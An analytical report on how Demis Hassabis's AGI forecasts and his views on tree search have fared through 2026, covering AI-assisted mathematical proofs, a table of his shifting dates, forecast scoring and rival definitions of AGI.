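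In a *Dædalus* interview, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis contradicted the 2025 announcement by saying that Deep Think converts a problem into a formal language and works on the proof until it is verifiably correct. That is a fair description of AlphaProof, and the endnote to his remark cites the AlphaProof paper, so he or the editors probably mixed up the two systems. The announcement is the better source because Deep Think's technical leads wrote it at the time.

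If so, the results from the two years fit poorly with the strict version of Hassabis's forecast. In 2024 DeepMind had a system that combined AlphaZero's search with a formal proof checker, and a year later a general model without the checker scored higher in much less time. The problems were different and Gemini had improved, so this was not a controlled test of search. But it suggests that explicit tree search was not the quickest way to a gold medal, even for DeepMind, which had long experience with it.

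### Tree search during training

DeepSeek had tried and failed to use tree search to improve the model itself, as AlphaZero does. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) got a version of this to work on a small scale in *DeepSearch*. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had already gone through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning and continued training it with Monte Carlo tree search.

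For each hard maths problem, the model generates several possible next steps, and the search selects which unfinished solution to extend. A program compares each final answer with the known one and scores it +1 if they match or −1 if they don't. The method then passes this score back along the steps that led to the answer, with more weight on the later ones. Each step therefore gets its own reward, whereas in R1's training every part of an answer shared the same one. Because the scores come from checked answers, the method does not need the separately trained value model that DeepSeek had struggled with.

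If the search finds no right answer, the model learns from the wrong answer it was most confident about. Searching every problem would take too much computation, so the researchers kept only those the model solved less than a quarter of the time, and they stored any solutions the search found.

The model's average score on six maths benchmarks rose by only a little over one percentage point, from 61.70% to 62.95%, using 330 GPU hours. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 61.78% with about the same computation, and only 62.02% with 1,883 GPU hours, more than five times as many.

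The basic form of tree search made the model worse, lowering the average to 60.27%. Wu and colleagues had to change how the method scored steps, how it turned those scores into training signals and how it chose the next step to explore before it clearly beat the starting model. This fits DeepSeek's experience that AlphaZero's method does not transfer easily to text. *DeepSearch*, which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, shows that researchers can overcome these difficulties with a small model on problems with known answers, but not that the method would help a leading model.

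### Hassabis's interpretation in 2026

In the March article, Hassabis still listed search as a separate ingredient of AGI, and he called AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. He also wrote that the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but he didn't say which techniques.

He went further in April, when he told Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator that thinking modes and chain-of-thought reasoning in all the leading models were "aspects of what was sort of pioneered with AlphaGo coming back now" (StationLM's transcript, *How to Build the Future*, 2026). He added that DeepMind was revisiting its older ideas, including Monte Carlo tree search, and expected many of the next few years' advances to come from them.

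Reasoning models do resemble AlphaGo in some ways. Both learn by reinforcement learning, and both get better results with more time to think. Hassabis had also spoken of chaining thoughts together in 2024, before reasoning models appeared, and Schultz and colleagues treated chain of thought as a form of internal planning. But if every model that thinks before it answers counts as a descendant of AlphaGo, the forecast becomes very hard to prove wrong, because almost any plausible AGI would do that. R1 would count as evidence for a forecast about adding search, even though DeepSeek built it after giving up on tree search.

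Hassabis's other remarks in April are more useful because he distinguished what the models already do from what he thinks they need. He called current thinking methods "fairly brute force" and suggested that a system could monitor a chain of thought and step in halfway through. He said that when he plays chess against Gemini and reads its reasoning, it sometimes considers a move, identifies it as a blunder, fails to find anything better and plays it anyway.

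AlphaZero's search makes this kind of mistake less likely because it turns to other moves when a move's average value falls. A chain of thought doesn't keep track of these values unless the model does so in the text. Hassabis thought fixing this might take only "one or two tweaks", which is a much weaker claim than that AGI needs AlphaZero-like planning on top of the model. The example also comes from a game on which general models have had little specialised training. Schultz and colleagues' model played chess at a very high level even without search.

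### The mathematics of 2026

In 2024, Hassabis claimed that large models would need planning search and that AI systems could not yet ask the right question. Mathematics is a good test of both claims because AI solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026.

The first case is the unit distance problem. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among n points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. He showed that points arranged in a grid give a number of such pairs that grows like n^(1 + c / log log n), where c is a positive constant. This exponent falls towards 1 as n increases, and he conjectured that the same is true even for the arrangements with the most pairs. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number, so their exponent does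 not fall towards 1.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), in which mathematicians simplified and checked the proof, reports that an internal OpenAI model generated the mathematics "in one shot". People then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the explanation. According to *Beyond the Library* (2026), another AI system turned the argument into 14,831 lines of Lean, taking two earlier published results as given.

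"One shot" suggests that nobody guided the model through a series of attempts, but the system may still have explored several lines of thought in parallel before producing the proof. Explicit search is therefore neither confirmed nor ruled out in this case.

A later experiment did use explicit search on the same problem. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a program that organises many AI agents around an existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system ran 15 rounds of exploration without internet access, carrying forward partial results, objections and failed attempts to choose what to try next. It produced a 22-page draft using the central approach of OpenAI's proof, which it had found independently.

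One model apparently produced the proof in a single attempt, while another reached the same approach with an outer program and 15 rounds. This fits Hassabis's principle that a better model needs less search, though the comparison is loose because the single attempt may have involved a great deal of exploration that nobody outside OpenAI saw. The comparison also suggests a more modest role for search than Hassabis gave it, as a way to get more from the current model until a stronger one no longer needs it.

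DeepMind's December 2026 result on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture relied more clearly on a program outside the model. The conjecture concerns number systems in which a number can have more than one factorisation into primes. Adding √−5 to the whole numbers, for example, gives 6 two factorisations, 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors can be broken down further. Mathematicians use an object called the class group to measure how badly unique factorisation fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted statistics for these groups across families of number systems.

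DeepMind proved one of those predictions, which concerns the elements of a class group whose fifth power is the identity. The number of such elements is always a power of 5 (1, 5, 25 and so on), and the average over the family in question is exactly 2. The average would be 2, for example, if three quarters of the groups had one such element and a quarter had five. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that mathematicians had settled the corresponding case for 3 in 1971 but could not even show that the average for 5 was finite.

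Two multi-agent systems, Cogentic and Aletheia2, worked on the proof using an internal version of Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano was the only human collaborator. According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, Cogentic generated the arguments. It also wrote the Lean version of the main theorems, which passed the checker.

A multi-agent system calls the model many times, so this result is closer to Hassabis's "on top" design than OpenAI's result is. But a team of agents can divide up a proof without much search. The result therefore supports the general idea of building a larger system around a model, but not copying AlphaZero in particular.

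The two cases show more clearly that people ask the questions. Erdős posed the first problem, and Cohen and Lenstra posed the second. Faisal's *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Cogentic produced six research papers with no human involvement beyond the initial prompt. Those papers also addressed established problems, such as how quickly a computer can factor a whole number. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) found that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

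In the *Dædalus* interview, Hassabis gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of the kind of conjecture that AI could not come up with. AI systems helped prove it in November 2026, a far greater achievement than anything he described in 2024. His distinction between proposing a conjecture and proving one still holds, because Bernhard Riemann had proposed the hypothesis 167 years earlier.

His broader claim that AI could not form a hypothesis has held up less well. In March 2026, Hassabis reported that DeepMind's AI co-scientist, in which agents debate scientific ideas, had read decades of literature on antimicrobial resistance and independently reached a hypothesis that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing. The researchers chose the problem, but the system proposed an explanation they had found worth testing.

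## 2010 to 2026: how his date for AGI moved, and how it can be scored

Hassabis has forecast when AGI will arrive many times, usually as a number of years from the day he spoke. The table converts his main forecasts into calendar dates.

| When he spoke | What he said | Calendar dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, as he recalled it in 2024 | a 20-year project | about 2030 |
| May 2023 | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | by May 2033 |
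| February 2024 | "wouldn't be surprised" by AGI-like systems within the next decade | by February 2034 |
| January 2025 | "probably three to five years away" | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| March 2025 | five to ten years | March 2030 to March 2035 |
| April 2026, to Garry Tan | "like 2030 or something like this" | about 2030 |
| April 2026, in another interview | a very good chance within five years | by April 2031 |
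| May 2026 | around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 |
| June 2026 | three to five years, give or take a year at most | June 2029 to June 2031, or a year wider each way |
| October 2026 | two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

Every range except the last includes at least part of 2030, but some are hard to reconcile. Kantrowitz (2025) published the forecast of three to five years on 23 January 2025 in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*. About two months later, Hassabis said five to ten years at a briefing in London, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade*. These ranges don't overlap, though he defined AGI in nearly the same way both times. He was probably speaking loosely, so small shifts between interviews may mean very little.

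In his October 2026 forecast, unlike the earlier ones, Hassabis said he was changing his mind. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told the Wall Street Journal, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon'*. The middle of his October range is April 2029, which is 14 months earlier than the middle of his June 2026 range (June 2030) but slightly later than the middle of his January 2025 range (January 2029). Kanchwala also notes that news outlets disagree about what he said in early 2026, with some citing ranges longer than three to five years.

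Hassabis gave only general reasons for expecting AGI sooner. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he had become more confident that the industry had found the right technical path, and he could see agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) starting to work. The reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 may also have influenced him. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the October change partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug discovery company. It doesn't quote him saying this, and its evidence, such as a $2.1 billion funding round, has little to do with general intelligence.

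Hassabis also has motives for calling AGI close that are separate from the evidence. He told Axios that he had used "a little bit provocative" terms, including "foothills of the singularity", partly to make governments and economists prepare. He was explaining his choice of words, not his dates, but he clearly wants the public to feel some urgency. He is also a senior executive of a company that sells AI. On 5 August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he told staff at the time that AGI was close at hand.

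### Why the 2024 forecast is hard to score

When Hassabis told Patel that he "wouldn't be surprised", he gave no probability. Someone who thinks an event has a 20% chance can honestly say this, and so can someone who thinks it has an 80% chance. The Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts, shows how much the difference matters:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If AGI arrives by February 2034, an 80% forecast scores 0.04 and a 20% forecast scores 0.64. If it doesn't, the two scores swap. Hassabis's sentence is compatible with both forecasts, so nobody can score it.

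Hassabis's forecast is very hard to prove wrong. It could come true at any time, but nobody can count it as a miss until 2034, and even then he could point out that he never said AGI was likely.

He did not define "AGI-like" either. It could mean AGI itself or something slightly short of it. He had drawn a similar distinction in May 2023, when he expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years" but AGI "maybe within a decade" (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*). If "AGI-like" means the weaker kind of system, the forecast is much easier to meet.

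Other forecasters have the same problem. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) objects that nobody can grade this prediction because the report does not define AGI. Lee contrasts the prediction with those of LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median date was 2050.

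That is about twenty years later than Hassabis's date, and the definitions don't seem to explain the gap. Hassabis sets no limit on cost, but he requires every human cognitive ability, not just 90% of tasks, so his standard is in most ways harder to meet. The panel expected slower progress. It answered in April and early May 2026, before AI produced most of that year's major mathematical results.

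Hassabis's October 2026 forecast will be easier to check than his 2024 one, because it ends in October 2029 and he has explained what he means by AGI. He still hasn't given a probability.

### What counts as AGI

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that an AGI should have every human cognitive ability, including those that very few people have, and be "pretty consistent" across all of them. His benchmark was whether a system could invent its own scientific hypotheses. He asked whether one could have "come up with relativity" in Einstein's day "with the information that he had".

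This became known as the Einstein test, and reports of it differ. In Kanchwala's version, developers train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) gives the cut-off as 1901 and the goal as Einstein's 1905 papers, which include special relativity. Hassabis had not named a year in January 2025, and he may have used both versions since. The 1901 version would require a system to discover special relativity, which a system with the 1911 cut-off would already know and would have to extend to gravity.

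Either version would be difficult to run. The system would have far less training text than a modern model, and might fail for that reason alone. Researchers would also need to remove every later footnote or new edition that reveals the answer. Even naming the problem would be a hint, since part of Einstein's achievement was to see that there was one.

Hassabis proposed a simpler test in the Y Combinator interview with Tan. He would ask a system for a game that people can learn in five minutes and play in an afternoon but need many lifetimes to master, and he would want it to come back with Go. He said current systems clearly could not do this. He then allowed that they might already be capable of it if a sufficiently creative person used them, in which case the result would depend on the person as much as on the AI.

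His co-founder Shane Legg distinguishes two levels of AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while "full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg would accept a system as minimal AGI if it passed a broad set of ordinary tasks and teams with full access to it then spent months looking for weak points without finding any.

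Legg's date has been steadier than Hassabis's. *Shane Legg's Vision* (Losey, 2023) reported that in 2023 Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, the date Patel put to Hassabis a few months later. The Decoder reported that Legg again gave 50% by 2028 in a later interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, this time specifically for minimal AGI.

In 2024 Legg seemed more optimistic than Hassabis, but that may no longer be true. Legg has said that full AGI would follow minimal AGI by three to six years, so if minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI would arrive between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis's standard for AGI is close to Legg's full AGI, and his October 2026 range ends in 2029.

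### OpenAI's claim to have reached AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026).

This was not quite a formal declaration. When a reporter asked whether it was one, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. Siegler (2026) quotes the exchange from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

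It is also unclear which definition Brockman was applying. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes the company's charter, which requires "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The charter's definition is easier to check, but Brockman's remarks did not show that Astra met it. Australian specialists disputed the claim that AGI had arrived, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

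In October, Hassabis still put AGI two to three years away, so he evidently did not think anyone had reached it. He said then that AGI, unlike existing models, would reason consistently and have original ideas, as InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) reported. Someone who accepts Brockman's view could count the February 2024 forecast as fulfilled after two and a half years, but it would remain unfulfilled by Hassabis's own standard.

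### What Hassabis thought was missing

In April 2026 Hassabis told Tan that AGI would need four things researchers had not yet solved: continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and more consistent performance. Continual learning means taking in new knowledge after training and keeping it, as people do.

Hassabis explained the memory problem by comparing a model's context window, the text and other data it can take into account at one time, to human working memory. Working memory holds about seven items, while a context window can hold a million tokens or more. But developers put everything into the window, he said, including things that are wrong or unimportant, and the model must still find what matters for the decision at hand. For live video, a million tokens lasts only about 20 minutes. The brain is more selective, he said, and replays important episodes during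 sleep to fit them into what it already knows.

Hassabis thought gradual improvements to existing techniques might solve all this. He put the odds that AGI still needed "one or two big ideas" at about 50-50, and didn't expect it to need more. That estimate is unusually clear by his standards, and it makes his date less certain than it sounds. If a big idea is missing, the date depends on when somebody has it, and that is very hard to predict.

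Consistency matters most when a system works alone, because small error rates compound. If a system gets each step of a 20-step task right 97% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰), assuming the errors are independent and it never corrects them. So a model can do very well on single questions and still be unreliable on long tasks.

### The case against short dates

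People have made overconfident predictions about AI since the 1950s, when the field's founders hoped that a single summer of work could bring significant advances. Sceptics see Hassabis's forecasts as part of the same pattern, and point out that he predicts AGI soon while listing many abilities that AI still lacks. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz that AI still lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones) and long-term memory, and that it was "pretty far away" from real invention. Moments later he said AGI was three to five years off. Some of these problems are old, and researchers were publishing on hierarchical reinforcement learning in the early 1990s.

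The best reply is that recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated it most. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly.

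This is a better reply to the argument from past failures than to the argument from missing abilities. Todd's evidence concerns measurable progress over a short period, and a system can improve quickly on tests while still being unable to learn continually. Hassabis's list of missing abilities has changed. In January 2025 he said that models lacked reasoning, and by April 2026 he was asking for long-term reasoning. But memory was on the list in February 2024 and was still there more than two years later.

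As a rough correction, Todd suggests that what company leaders expect in six months tends to take six to 18 months. Applying the same factor of one to three to Hassabis's October 2026 forecast would turn two to three years into two to nine, putting AGI between late 2028 and late 2035. Eighteen months of data is too little to tell whether the correction works for forecasts this long, but the wider range shows how much a modest bias would matter.
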